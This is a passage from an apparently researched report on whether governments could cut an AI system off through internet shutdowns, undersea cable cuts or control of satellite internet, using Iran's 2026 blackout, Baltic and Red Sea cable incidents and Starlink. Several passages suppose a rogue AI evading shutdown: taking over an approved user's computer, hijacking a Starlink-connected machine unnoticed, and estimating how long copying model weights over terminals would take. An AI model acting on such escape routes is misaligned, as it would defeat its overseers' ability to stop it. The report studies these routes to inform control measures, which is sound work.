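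Iran also has a domestic internet, the National Information Network, which it began building more than a decade ago. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it from inside the country in 2012. They found that Iranian networks were exchanging traffic using private addresses of the kind used in homes and offices, which the public internet doesn't carry. Machines on the network can exchange data with each other, but outsiders can't contact them.

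In January 2026 the authorities took down the domestic network too, along with privileged users' SIM cards and many landlines. IODA cites Project Ainita, a group that follows Iran's internet, which judged that the shutdown looked rushed because the network and the privileged SIM cards had both stayed up in 2025. The government did not keep domestic connections off for nearly as long as foreign ones. By 18 January approved services were coming back on the domestic network, more than a week before the wider reopening. Evidence about the domestic network is thin because measuring it requires people inside Iran, and IODA warns that the authorities would regard such measurement as sedition.

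None of these methods turns a computer off, so an AI model in a Tehran data centre could have kept doing purely local work for all 88 days. A foreign model would have lost its Iranian users unless officials had approved it, as they approved ChatGPT in January.

The approved connections that stay up during a shutdown would be the obvious target for a rogue AI. Tying each one to a verified person and a fixed address makes abuse easier to trace, but software that took over an approved user's computer would have that user's access. A government trying to cut off an AI system rather than protesters would need a much shorter list of approved users, and would have to check their computers as well as the users themselves.

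Merely slowing the internet down would probably do little to stop an AI system. Aceto and colleagues studied traffic from Iran to Cloudflare in the first days of January, when connections were unreliable but the national cut had not yet begun. Human-generated traffic fell to about 35% of its earlier maximum, while the share from bots rose. The researchers attribute this to bad connections frustrating people but hardly affecting automated programs, which simply try again.

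### How often it happens

The usual count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Its report *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together about half the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability, with 64. Elections and school exams led to about a dozen each.

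The 313 shutdowns counted across 52 countries include partial disruptions, so not every one of those countries lost internet access entirely. Some shutdowns affected a single district, such as Tamu township in Myanmar, where soldiers cut phone and internet lines during a campaign of air strikes. Others blocked a single app, as Kenya did with Telegram during school exams. The count also includes slowdowns, such as in Togo, where the authorities slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight for more than two months.

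In other cases the method lowers the count. Access Now counts each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the internet is cut. Iraq's exams therefore appear as six shutdowns, although they involved 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region.

Cloudflare looks for large disruptions that show up in its own traffic, and it finds far fewer. It observed only one government-directed shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 and none in the first, although Rosson and Anthonio say there was a shutdown somewhere every day that year. Both findings can be true because governments routinely cut off a town or an app but fairly rarely cut off a whole country.

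Whole-country cuts became more prominent in 2026. Uganda and Iran had long blackouts in the first quarter. In the second quarter, Ohlsen recorded three exam-related shutdowns in Iraq, each lasting about 90 minutes, and ten in Sudan. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) again covers government shutdowns, along with power failures and natural disasters.

Sudan shut down its internet ten times between 13 and 23 April, each time from about 13:45 to 17:15, to match the exam timetable. This suggests that, with practice and the right arrangements, a government can shut down the internet nationwide repeatedly and on schedule, and restore it the same afternoon.

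Long shutdowns are also becoming more common. Of the shutdowns in the 2025 count, 75 were still going when 2026 began, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end date are increasing each year.

### Two gateways or two thousand

Iran's government can cut the country off because it arranged the network to allow it. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) describes a policy that required every Iranian network to connect through the national telecom company. Today the two main gateways are TIC and a smaller one, mostly for universities, at the state-run Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences. According to Aceto and colleagues, the government reportedly controls all the major operators in one way or another.

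The January data show the effect of that design. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared three kinds of operator under separate management. The number of visible machines fell by 98.7% at the state telecom companies, 95.5% at commercial internet providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. If each company had carried out the order itself, the declines would probably have varied more, as they did in 2019. More likely, somebody acted at the gateway and disconnected the networks behind it.

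To measure how other countries differ, Ivanović, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Charting Censorship Resilience and Global Internet Reachability*, counted the border networks in eight countries. They defined a border network as one with at least one direct link to a network abroad.

| Country | Networks | Border networks | Share at the border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 481 | 25 | 5% |
| China | 534 | 94 | 18% |
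| India | 2,537 | 209 | 8% |
| Switzerland | 654 | 308 | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 1,562 | 861 | 55% |
| Russia | 4,957 | 1,139 | 23% |
| United States | 17,934 | 2,173 | 12% |
| Brazil | 8,174 | 2,285 | 28% |

Iran's figure is higher than two because it counts every organisation with a foreign link, however little traffic that link carries. A complete shutdown like Iran's would need the cooperation of 308 organisations in Switzerland, which has a tenth of Iran's population, and more than 2,000 in the United States.

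However, the number of border networks overstates how spread out the traffic is. Ivanović and colleagues simulated the paths that data takes out of each country under today's routing to estimate how many a few border networks could block. In the United States, a single network could block 26% of outgoing paths, and five could block 68%. They also cite earlier work that found the number of networks needed to choke a country's traffic was low and falling.

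Other countries have bottlenecks too. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) found 34 countries in which a single network could see incoming traffic bound for more than 40% of the nation's addresses. A government in one of those countries might be able to disrupt much of that traffic by contacting one operator, though 40% is far below the 99% that Iran achieved.

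The simulation follows the paths that networks currently prefer, which would change in a shutdown, so it does not show that five American companies could take two-thirds of the country offline. If the five withdrew their routes, BGP would start moving traffic within minutes to the remaining 2,168 border networks, as far as they had the contracts and capacity to carry it. The internet might then be very slow, which, judging by the bots in Iran, would hinder people more than software.

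Iran's newer method would work better at first. If the five kept announcing their routes but discarded the packets, BGP would show no fault, and neighbouring networks would keep sending them traffic until engineers noticed the problem and redirected it by hand. Engineers in Iran had nowhere else to send the traffic, but those in the United States would, unless the order also covered the smaller border networks. Many of those are likely to be businesses and universities that have never received such an order and may have no procedure for obeying one.

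### What would count as a demonstration

Nobody has shown that a country with hundreds of independent border networks can cut itself off. Cloudflare reported national shutdowns in four countries in the first half of 2026 (Iran, Uganda, Iraq and Sudan). Only Iran appears in the table above, and it has the fewest border networks of the eight countries listed.

The clearest evidence would be an actual shutdown, or a national drill, in one of the countries lower down the table. Russia, which has 1,139 border networks, would be especially informative. Access Now counted 19 shutdowns there in 2025, though someone outside the country caused at least one of them. Researchers would need to see traffic collapse at about the same time on networks with different owners, then stay down for days while engineers looked for ways around the block. A fall in announced routes or a steep drop in traffic in the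 first hour would not be enough.

A smaller experiment could answer part of the question without taking anyone offline. A regulator could ask a country's largest border networks to discard packets addressed to a test block of addresses abroad, while other networks tried to reach it. Engineers could measure how much traffic got through by other routes, and how soon. Repeating this with 5, 20 and 100 networks taking part would show how many organisations have to obey for the block to work. It would not show whether they would obey in an emergency, or whether anyone could legally order them to.

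The standard for counting a country as cut off should be high. In June 2025 Iran's government stopped about 90% of the country's international traffic, but millions of people still found ways to connect to the internet abroad.

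## What happens when undersea cables are cut

A broken undersea cable stops all the traffic passing through it until a ship repairs it, whereas a government that blocks traffic at its border can choose what gets through and reverse the decision the same day. Undersea cables carry an estimated 99% of international data traffic, according to *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025), a review by the security company Recorded Future. In most places, cutting one cable does not isolate the country or any AI system in it, because networks move the traffic to other cables within seconds. The exceptions are places with only one cable, or where several fail together.

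### How a cable breaks and how a ship repairs it

In the open ocean, an undersea cable is about as thick as a garden hose, and it carries data as pulses of light through glass fibres. Most breaks happen near the coast, in less than 200 metres of water, where ships drop anchor and trawlers drag their gear along the seabed. Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* gives the usual figure of 150 to 200 faults a year, from the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body. Accidents with anchors and fishing equipment cause 70 to 80% of these faults, and landslides, earthquakes and abrasion cause about another 10%.

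Undersea cables develop three or four faults a week, few of which make the news. SubTel Forum, an industry publisher, found 237 publicly reported faults between 2015 and 2024, when the usual rate would have produced at least 1,500. Most of the unreported faults had no noticeable effect because traffic could take another route.

Engineers on shore can locate a break by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing its reflection. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reflection that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from a break 1,000 kilometres away. A ship sails to the spot and retrieves the cable with a remotely operated vehicle. The crew splices in a new section, tests the line and lowers it back to the seabed. A typical repair costs between $1 million and $3 million.

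Much of the delay comes before repair work begins. About 60 ships lay and maintain the world's cables, and fewer than 20 of them are dedicated to repairs. A government may take a month or more to let a repair ship into its waters. In April 2024, a cable break off Indonesia cut Bangladesh's internet capacity by a third. Indonesia's shipping rules delayed the repair for several weeks, and it was not finished until 28 June. Recorded Future cites an average repair time of 40 days in 2023.

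If every fault took that long, 16 to 22 cables would be out of service at any moment, or roughly 3% of the 597 that Recorded Future counted in April 2025, including some still under construction. The internet as a whole routinely keeps working through outages on this scale.

### Two cuts in the Baltic

At about 08:00 UTC on 17 November 2024, the BCS East-West Interlink between Sweden and Lithuania stopped working. C-Lion1, between Finland and Germany, failed 18 hours later. Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian investigators concluded that a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, had severed both cables by dragging its anchor.

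The effects are unusually well documented because the region has many measuring devices. RIPE NCC, the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, runs more than 800 "anchors", machines that send each other test packets every four minutes and record delays and losses. In *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?*, Aben compared the measurements from just before and just after each cut. About 20% of the paths between Swedish and Lithuanian anchors became slower, and the worst-affected tenth slowed by 10 to 20 milliseconds. About 30% of the paths between Finnish and German anchors became slower. Packet loss did not rise at the time of either cut.

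The delay also rose in a single step, as it would if traffic had moved to a longer route with spare capacity. If the remaining cables had been short of capacity, Aben would have expected lost packets or a gradual rise in delay instead.

A second analysis, *Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Breaks with RIPE Atlas* (Viviers, 2025), traced where traffic went after the C-Lion1 cut by sorting 2,141 paths between German and Finnish anchors according to what changed.

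| What changed | Paths | Share of all paths | Share of this group slowed by more than 3 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic passed through different networks | 637 | 29.8% | 25.9% |
| Traffic stayed in the same networks but took a different route inside them | 1,044 | 48.8% | 38% |
| Neither of these visibly changed | 460 | 21.5% | 5.2% |

In the first kind of change, BGP switched networks to routes through other neighbours. The second kind came from each network's rules for choosing among its own lines. For the remaining 460 paths, Viviers infers that operators' equipment moved the connection between the same two routers onto another circuit, which would leave the visible addresses unchanged. But a path that had never used C-Lion1 would look the same, so 460 is probably an overcount. Across all three groups, about 27% of the paths slowed by more than three milliseconds, far too little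 for a person to notice.

Cloudflare's data also showed no apparent effect on traffic in any of the four countries, even though the cable to Lithuania had carried about a third of that country's internet capacity (Belson, 2024, *Resilient Internet connectivity in Europe mitigates impact from multiple cable cuts*). More than 20 undersea cables land in Sweden and more than ten in Finland, and land lines cross the borders as well. In a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024), the RIPE researchers also credit the use of varied transit providers and widely scattered exchange points by networks in the region.

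### The Red Sea and West Africa

Rerouting worked less well in the Red Sea, where many of the cables between Europe and Asia run. Four of them failed on 5 September 2025. Stergiopoulos (2025), in *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, found that the delay between anchors in France and India rose by about 100 milliseconds. One path that had gone through the Middle East instead ran from Mumbai to Europe via the United States.

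Strachan (2025), in *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, an earlier version of the same talk, reports that packet loss also rose by up to 50% and that losses continued over the next 24 hours. This figure may overstate the share of packets lost. In the Baltic study, Aben counted a test as a loss if any one of its three packets disappeared. If Strachan used the same measure, a rate of 50% would mean that about a fifth of packets were lost, assuming the losses were random.

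Data could still travel between France and India, and someone in Mumbai using an AI model in Paris would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second of delay. Lost packets cause more trouble, because the sender has to resend them and most software then slows its sending rate. Long transfers, such as copying a model's weights, would be affected most.

The cables also stayed out of service far longer than those cut in the Baltic. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that repairs to three of the four cables took five months, and that the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. In an earlier Red Sea accident, in February 2024, a Houthi missile hit a cargo ship, which dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking and broke three cables. Repairs took six months. Yemen's government refused to let them begin on one cable because TeleYemen, one of the cable's owners, had a branch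 under Houthi control.

On 14 March 2024 an underwater landslide in a canyon off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables at once and knocked people offline in West Africa. Stergiopoulos measured only 20 to 30 milliseconds of extra delay and some packet loss between Britain and South Africa, at the two ends of the route, but countries in between fared much worse. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded disruptions in at least 16 of them. Liberia's disruption lasted more than 12 hours, and several Nigerian banks went offline. Only one repair ship was dedicated to Africa at the time, and it was docked in Cape Town.

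Two months later, two cables on the other side of the continent failed while some of the Red Sea damage was still unrepaired. Kenya's operators moved traffic to a third cable. Tanzania had fewer alternatives and had worse disruption.

### Islands

In January 2022, a volcanic eruption in Tonga set off an underwater landslide that broke the country's only cable to the outside world. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that Tonga was isolated for five weeks, though satellites carried a little traffic. Full restoration took almost 18 months.

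A second cable does not always prevent an outage. In February 2023, ships damaged both cables between Taiwan and the Matsu Islands. A backup microwave link restored about 5% of the capacity, and the islands did not regain full internet access until April.

On an island with several providers, one may still depend on a single line. On 21 June 2026 a fibre cut near Saint Lucia took Karib Cable, one of the island's largest providers, almost completely offline for about 20 hours. Ohlsen found that the country's total traffic fell by about 60%, so customers of other companies were still online.

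All five of Vietnam's undersea cables were damaged in February 2023, which cut the country's data capacity by 75%, and repairs lasted until November. The country stayed connected because its operators bought spare capacity on lines across its land borders, though the internet was slow at busy times.

### Why a fourth cable may not help

Recorded Future examined 44 publicly reported cases of cable damage in 2024 and the first half of 2025 and grouped them into 32 incidents. Three caused serious and prolonged disruption: the Red Sea accident of February 2024, the West African landslide, and the East African failures of May 2024. Each involved at least two cables. According to the review, a bad outage is more likely when there are too few cables, when cables follow the same route, and when there are too few repair ships.

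Three of the 32 incidents led to major outages, but that share overstates the danger because minor faults rarely become public. At the usual rate, there would have been 225 to 300 faults in those 18 months, so roughly one in a hundred led to a major outage.

An example shows how the three risk factors interact. Suppose each cable to an island is out of service 2% of the time, independently of the others, and any one of them can carry all the island's traffic. The island is offline only when every cable is down. With two cables the probability is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and each further cable multiplies it by 0.02. But if a shared cause, such as a landslide across the route or a fire at the building where all the cables come ashore, disables every cable 0.1% of the time, the island is offline at least that often, however many cables it has.

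| Cables | Time offline per year with independent faults only | With the shared cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.3 days | 7.7 days |
| 2 | 3.5 hours | 12.3 hours |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 5 seconds | 8.8 hours |

The shared cause adds almost nine hours of downtime a year, no matter how many cables the island has. Beyond the second or third cable, the island would gain far more from a cable on a different route than from another on the same one. The shared risk is also easy to miss, because nine hours a year could mean one five-week outage, like Tonga's, every 96 years.

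Slow repairs also weaken this protection. If repairs took twice as long, each cable would be down 4% of the time. An island with two independent cables would then be offline four times as long as before, and an island with three would be offline eight times as long. Even without a landslide, outages are not fully independent, because two broken cables may have to wait for the same repair ship. One working cable also cannot always carry all the traffic, as Vietnam found.

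Damage on land can cut off several undersea cables at once. Syria has three major undersea cables, yet in January 2025 saboteurs took the whole country offline for several hours by cutting fibre lines between Damascus and Homs. A second attack in March did the same. Madory's *Syrian Subsea Cable Link Downed in Latest Act of Telecom Sabotage* contrasts this with an attack in June 2026, when someone sawed through a line in a manhole. That line probably connected only one of the undersea cables to the national network, and traffic to Syria fell by 22%. Service returned in about 50 hours because the repair didn't need a ship.

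Ships can also damage neighbouring cables in succession. In August 2026, two of Australia's 16 undersea cables failed on the same day near Perth. The chief executive of a company involved said the faults were close together and came "straight after each other", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two undersea cables reportedly damaged off the coast of Perth*. Greenbaum (2026) reported in *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* that investigators were working on the assumption of sabotage. Confirmed sabotage is very rare, and the cable protection committee believes that nobody has verified a state-sponsored case since the Second World War.

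### The Gulf, and the autumn of 2026

The war that began in February 2026 put the cables in the Persian Gulf at risk, mainly through threats and stalled repairs. In May an Iranian military spokesman said the country would "impose fees on internet cables" (The National, 2026). Windward's *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’* then reported that Alcatel Submarine Networks, one of the world's largest cable installers, had suspended repairs in the Gulf. Alcatel had not replied to The National's questions, so the claim rests on Windward, a company that sells shipping data.

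Windward also called the Gulf cables the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia, which looks wrong. Mauldin points out that the Europe–Asia cables run through the Red Sea, about 900 miles from the Strait of Hormuz at their closest. TeleGeography, where Mauldin works, says the strait's cables account for less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth.

The Gulf states have more to lose, but none of them relies entirely on undersea cables. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have overland cables to Saudi Arabia, which gets most of its bandwidth through its Red Sea coast. The cables serving the United Arab Emirates mostly land at Fujairah, outside the strait. Mauldin doubts that the overland cables could carry all the traffic if the undersea cables failed. Repairs would be slow, because in March only one repair ship was inside the Gulf.

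The threats grew again in the autumn. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* reported that Iran had repeatedly threatened to attack cables and data centres if the United States and Israel launched another offensive. At least four vessels slowed and circled near the cables with their tracking systems off, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). Mike Constable, a cable consultant, told Scientific American that dragging an anchor there might also break cables that serve Iran. He considers the landing stations on shore easier targets, since drones can reach them.

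Cable faults elsewhere that autumn slowed the internet without cutting countries off. On 2 October, problems on links to Singapore and Hong Kong slowed the internet in the Philippines, and the operator PLDT rerouted most of its affected traffic (Status Is Down, *Philippine submarine-cable outage slows internet; PLDT reroutes most affected traffic*, 2026). The West Africa Cable System, one of the four cables that the 2024 landslide had damaged, failed again on 29 October between the two Congos. Backup routes kept Congo Telecom's customers online until the cable returned to service on 16 November (Telecompaper, *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruptioin*).

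Combs (2026) reported in *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says* that internet speeds in Pakistan fell significantly on 18 November. Dunya News' *Submarine cable fault disrupts internet connectivity in Pakistan* (2026) identified the faulty cable as SMW5 and said the authorities were moving traffic to other international links.

### What a cut can isolate

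A cut can isolate an island with one or two cables, or a stretch of coast whose cables all cross the same canyon. An AI model there would lose contact with the rest of the world, perhaps for weeks, but it could keep running, like a model in Iran during a shutdown. To isolate a country with many cables and good land lines, an attacker would have to break most of those connections within a few weeks of each other, before ships could repair the cables. The Baltic evidence suggests that the first few breaks would have almost no effect.

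Cutting cables would also be a clumsy way to switch off an AI system. No one could keep a hospital online through a severed cable, and after a false alarm the country might wait months for its connections to return.

It is harder to say how many places are as exposed as Tonga. Public maps show roughly where cables run, but Aben knows of no comprehensive public source on who uses them and under what conditions. RIPE's measurements show that the Baltic networks survived two cuts, but can't be used to predict what a third would have done. Coverage is thinner elsewhere, and Viviers notes that RIPE had much less data on the recent damage to Taiwan's cables.

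Better estimates would need data from each operator on which cables it uses, how much spare capacity it can call on, and where its cables share a seabed route, a landing station or an inland line. Researchers could then remove each shared point in a simulation and see who goes offline, much as Baran did with his grid of stations. They could also replace the invented 0.1% in the example with figures for real coasts. Operators have good reason to keep such data private, since a list of the points where many cables meet would also be useful to a saboteur. They may agree to share it only with regulators, in confidence.

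## Whether satellite internet removes the switch

A satellite terminal bypasses undersea cables and the filters at a country's border. It sends traffic up to a satellite, which relays it down to wherever the satellite company has a ground station. In Iran this kept some people online after the government had cut off almost everyone else. But a terminal works only as long as the company running the satellites allows it to. In most places that company is Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sells the service as Starlink.

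### From a rooftop to a ground station

Older internet satellites orbit 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and so appear fixed in the sky. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to one and back down. Starlink's satellites fly at roughly 550 kilometres, so the same trip takes about four milliseconds. But a low satellite covers a small area and passes out of a user's sky within minutes, so Starlink needs thousands of them.

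The user's terminal is a flat antenna that needs electricity and a clear view of the sky. It normally gets its position from GPS, finds a satellite and steers a narrow radio beam to follow it. The satellite relays the data to a ground station connected by fibre to the rest of the internet. If no ground station is within range, the satellite passes the data by laser to other satellites until one of them can reach a station, perhaps in another country. Starlink can therefore serve a country where it has no equipment of its own.

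SpaceX's central software assigns each terminal to a satellite and checks that the terminal belongs to a valid account. It also needs each terminal's approximate location so that a satellite can aim a beam there. SpaceX can therefore refuse service to one customer or to every terminal in an area.

### How big Starlink is

According to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*, Starlink had 11,100 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026. It had 5.0 million subscribers in March 2025. Starlink has more users than subscribers because people in a household or business often share one connection. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Starlink Now Reaches More People Than Live in China and India Combined* (2026), citing SpaceX's filings, reports that the company has about 75% of all active satellites that can manoeuvre.

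Starlink's main American rival, Amazon Leo, had just over 150 satellites in late 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Starlink doubles subscriber base*. The tracking site Orbital Radar reports that Amazon Leo is licensed for 3,232 and plans to open its service to consumers in five countries before the end of 2026. Even all 3,232 would be less than a third of Starlink's present fleet. China is also building its own constellations.

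Satellites still add only a little to the total capacity of cables. Starlink reports adding more than 270 terabits per second in 2025, with over 120 rocket launches, while a single large transatlantic cable, Google's Dunant, was designed for about 250. Satellite capacity is also spread around the planet, much of it over oceans. Iran covers about 0.3% of the Earth's surface, and an equal share of 270 terabits per second is about 0.9 terabits per second, or roughly 10 kilobits per second for each of Iran's 92 million people. Starlink's earlier satellites add to that, and the fleet is denser over Iran's latitudes than over the equator, but even several times as much capacity would not replace a national network.

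An AI system cut off by a national shutdown would need much less satellite capacity than the whole country would. A terminal that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take about four and a half days to send a one-terabyte file of model weights, and ten terminals sharing the job would take about 11 hours. A gigabit line would take a little over two hours. A single terminal would be enough for the system to keep directing work on machines abroad, because text instructions use very little data.

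### Three years of complaints about Iran

Starlink has no licence in Iran, and people there use smuggled terminals. Iran's government has complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board first considered the matter in March 2023.

Much of the argument is about who has to find the terminals. Iran says they are too small and portable to track down across a large, mountainous country. Norway, which registered Starlink's frequencies with the ITU on the company's behalf, replied that it was not practical for SpaceX to check whether every terminal in the world had been carried into a country where it wasn't authorised. The board did not accept this. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* records that Starlink had recently located and disabled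 more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area, and the board concluded that the company could do the same in Iran.

Norway then said it was unwilling to force the company to act without an explicit rule requiring it, and the United States said the board was exceeding its mandate. In 2026 the board strongly urged both countries to have SpaceX disable the terminals immediately, but conceded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies if they refused. Neither country replied before the board's next meeting, which ended on 3 July, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The board repeated its request and plans to raise the problem at a world radio conference in 2027.

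This is discouraging for anyone hoping to switch off an AI system through international law. The board knew the operator and the location, and had no doubt that the operator was technically able to comply, but it made no progress in more than three years.

Iran, however, is in an unusually weak position to make such a request. SpaceX has no licence there to lose, and the United States does not want to help Iran's government suppress protests. Most governments that allow Starlink have more influence. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, says that regulators may require it to work with a local partner or keep certain infrastructure inside the country, and that it can lose its authorisation if it breaks local rules. A government that licenses Starlink on such terms gains some of the control it has over its phone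 companies. Iran gave up that control when it banned the service, and the ban did not get rid of the terminals.

### Jamming, and the claims of October 2026

Iran's government could still attack the radio link. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a terminal receives, or drowns out the GPS signals it uses to find its position. In January 2026 internet rights groups reported that Iran was using military-grade mobile jammers (Prakash, 2026, *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). The jammers slowed or blocked connections and also degraded mobile phone signals. The authorities also searched homes in Tehran for dishes. Using Starlink carries a sentence of up to two years.

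Jamming works best over small areas. Suppose one jammer could block every terminal within ten kilometres, an area of 314 square kilometres. Three would be roughly enough for a city the size of Tehran, but covering all of Iran would take more than 5,000, even if their circles did not overlap. A government can therefore make Starlink unreliable in the neighbourhoods where people are protesting, while it still works in much of the country. That may be enough against a protest, but it is much less useful against an AI system, whose operators could put the terminal wherever there is no jammer.

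On 5 October 2026 Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body that oversees Iran's internet, claimed on national television that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time during the January protests. Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026), which carried the Agence France-Presse report, adds that he did not say what technology Iran had used. Eight days later Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported that the head of the same body had also claimed that systems for countering Starlink were ready.

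The evidence from January suggests that jamming Starlink was at most partly successful. Filterwatch, which monitors censorship in Iran, estimated that volunteers with Starlink terminals had connected thousands of people during the shutdown. Because the estimate comes from users and helpers inside the country, it doesn't show how many other terminals the jammers stopped.

Iran's complaints to the ITU also count against Aghamiri. On 13 January, five days into the shutdown, the country's mission in Geneva published a letter from its ambassador asking the ITU for immediate action. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), the letter accused "terrorist groups" of using terminals inside Iran to coordinate sabotage. Later in 2026, according to the ITU board's records, Iran reported that unauthorised terminals were still operating and that it lacked the equipment to locate them all.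 Iran would have had less reason to keep asking for action if it had a working countermeasure, though it might have done so anyway to pressure the United States.

Researchers outside SpaceX would find it hard to get better evidence. Terminal traffic joins the internet through SpaceX's network, so the scans and traffic graphs that researchers used to study the shutdown of Iranian networks mostly miss it. SpaceX could settle the question because it can see which terminals connected, where, and how much data they lost.

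### "Forced to completely cut electricity"

On 30 September, a few days before Aghamiri's television appearance, the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said nearly the opposite. He warned that if Starlink became widespread, the government would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. He also reportedly called Starlink's spread the final nail in the coffin of the state's control over the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collected several versions of the warning from posts on X.

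The two officials may both be partly right. Jamming and house searches can work against a few terminals in a few cities, but not when there is a terminal on every street.

Unlike Iran's earlier shutdowns, a power cut would stop the machines themselves, including any AI data centre without generators. It would also cut power to hospitals, banks and water pumps, and it might not stop the satellite terminals. A terminal that draws 75 watts can run for about 13 hours on a one-kilowatt-hour battery, or for as long as a generator has fuel. Digital Impact Lab found no other official repeating the threat and reads it mainly as an attempt to deter people from buying terminals. That seems right, given the harm a blackout would do. Even so, a minister responsible for the network has now said publicly that satellites could leave the state with no option less drastic than a blackout.

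### The switch that SpaceX holds

On 24 July 2025, Starlink stopped working around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX said the cause was a failure in the internal software services that run the core of its network. The satellites and terminals were undamaged but useless without that software. Starlink's thousands of satellites make it hard to destroy from outside, but unlike Baran's mesh, it depends on a central system.

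SpaceX proved that it can choose whom to disconnect when it disabled the 2,500 terminals, which an accident that takes everyone offline doesn't prove. The company has also made such choices in war. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet, arguing that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine's government depended on the service for its defence and could not overrule SpaceX.

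The power to decide rests with one person as well as one company. SpaceX told investors that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, enough to elect the whole board.

| Who acts | What they can do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government that bans Starlink | Jam terminals and seize them | Jammers cover small areas, and police must find each terminal |
| The same government, as a last resort | Cut the electricity | Batteries and generators, and the harm to everyone else |
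| A government that licenses Starlink | Threaten the licence | SpaceX may prefer to leave, and smuggled terminals may go on working |
| The ITU board | Urge Norway and the United States to act | It can't suspend Starlink's frequencies |
| SpaceX | Disable one terminal, one area or the whole service | Its own willingness, and knowing which terminals to disable |
| The United States | Order SpaceX to act | No public test of a worldwide order |

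Satellites therefore weaken a government's control over its people's access to the internet and strengthen SpaceX's. A country that tried to isolate a dangerous AI system by closing its internet gateways could fail because of a single satellite dish. With SpaceX's help, it could quickly close that route too, without visiting the building. Starlink is a good example both for people who think concentration makes an off switch possible and for people who think concentration is itself the danger.

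SpaceX's record under pressure is a poor guide to what it would do in an AI emergency. It has refused requests from Iran and Ukraine, but neither could penalise the company as the United States could. SpaceX needs American licences for its launches and radio frequencies, and it works extensively for the US government. It would probably obey a lawful American order to disable terminals, much as Anthropic disabled two of its models within hours in June 2026. But an order covering the entire service would also disconnect ships, aircraft and remote clinics, and nobody knows how long SpaceX would argue before complying.

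SpaceX would also have to know which terminals to disable. An AI system could take over a computer that already uses Starlink, while the customer keeps paying the bill and notices nothing. Its traffic would normally be encrypted, so SpaceX would see how much data was moving but not what it was for. If investigators couldn't identify the terminal, SpaceX would have to disconnect everyone in the area.

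SpaceX also merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so in some emergencies a government would be asking it to cut off its own product. It plans to put AI computing on satellites, in constellations of up to a million, though it admits that nobody has yet operated such a system. Local officials could not physically reach these computers or cut their power. SpaceX would control both the connection and the computer, and stopping either would depend mainly on its cooperation.

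Control of satellite internet may not stay so concentrated. When Amazon opens its service, a government that wants to close every satellite link in an area will need two American companies to agree. A Chinese constellation with customers abroad would give the Chinese government a say too. Customers would also depend less on Musk's judgement.

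## Whether the whole internet could be shut down at once

An AI system with copies in thirty countries would lose little if one of those countries went offline. To cut the copies off from each other, someone would have to shut down the internet nearly everywhere. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence is mostly theoretical. Physicists and engineers have argued since 2000 about whether the internet depends on a few vulnerable points to hold it together, and in 2025 a RAND researcher examined how the United States might attempt a shutdown.

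### Do hubs hold the internet together?

In Baran's mesh, every station had roughly the same number of links. The internet grew less evenly, and most networks have only a few neighbours while a small number have thousands. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tested how much this matters by building two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs. They then deleted nodes from each network and observed the effect on those that remained.

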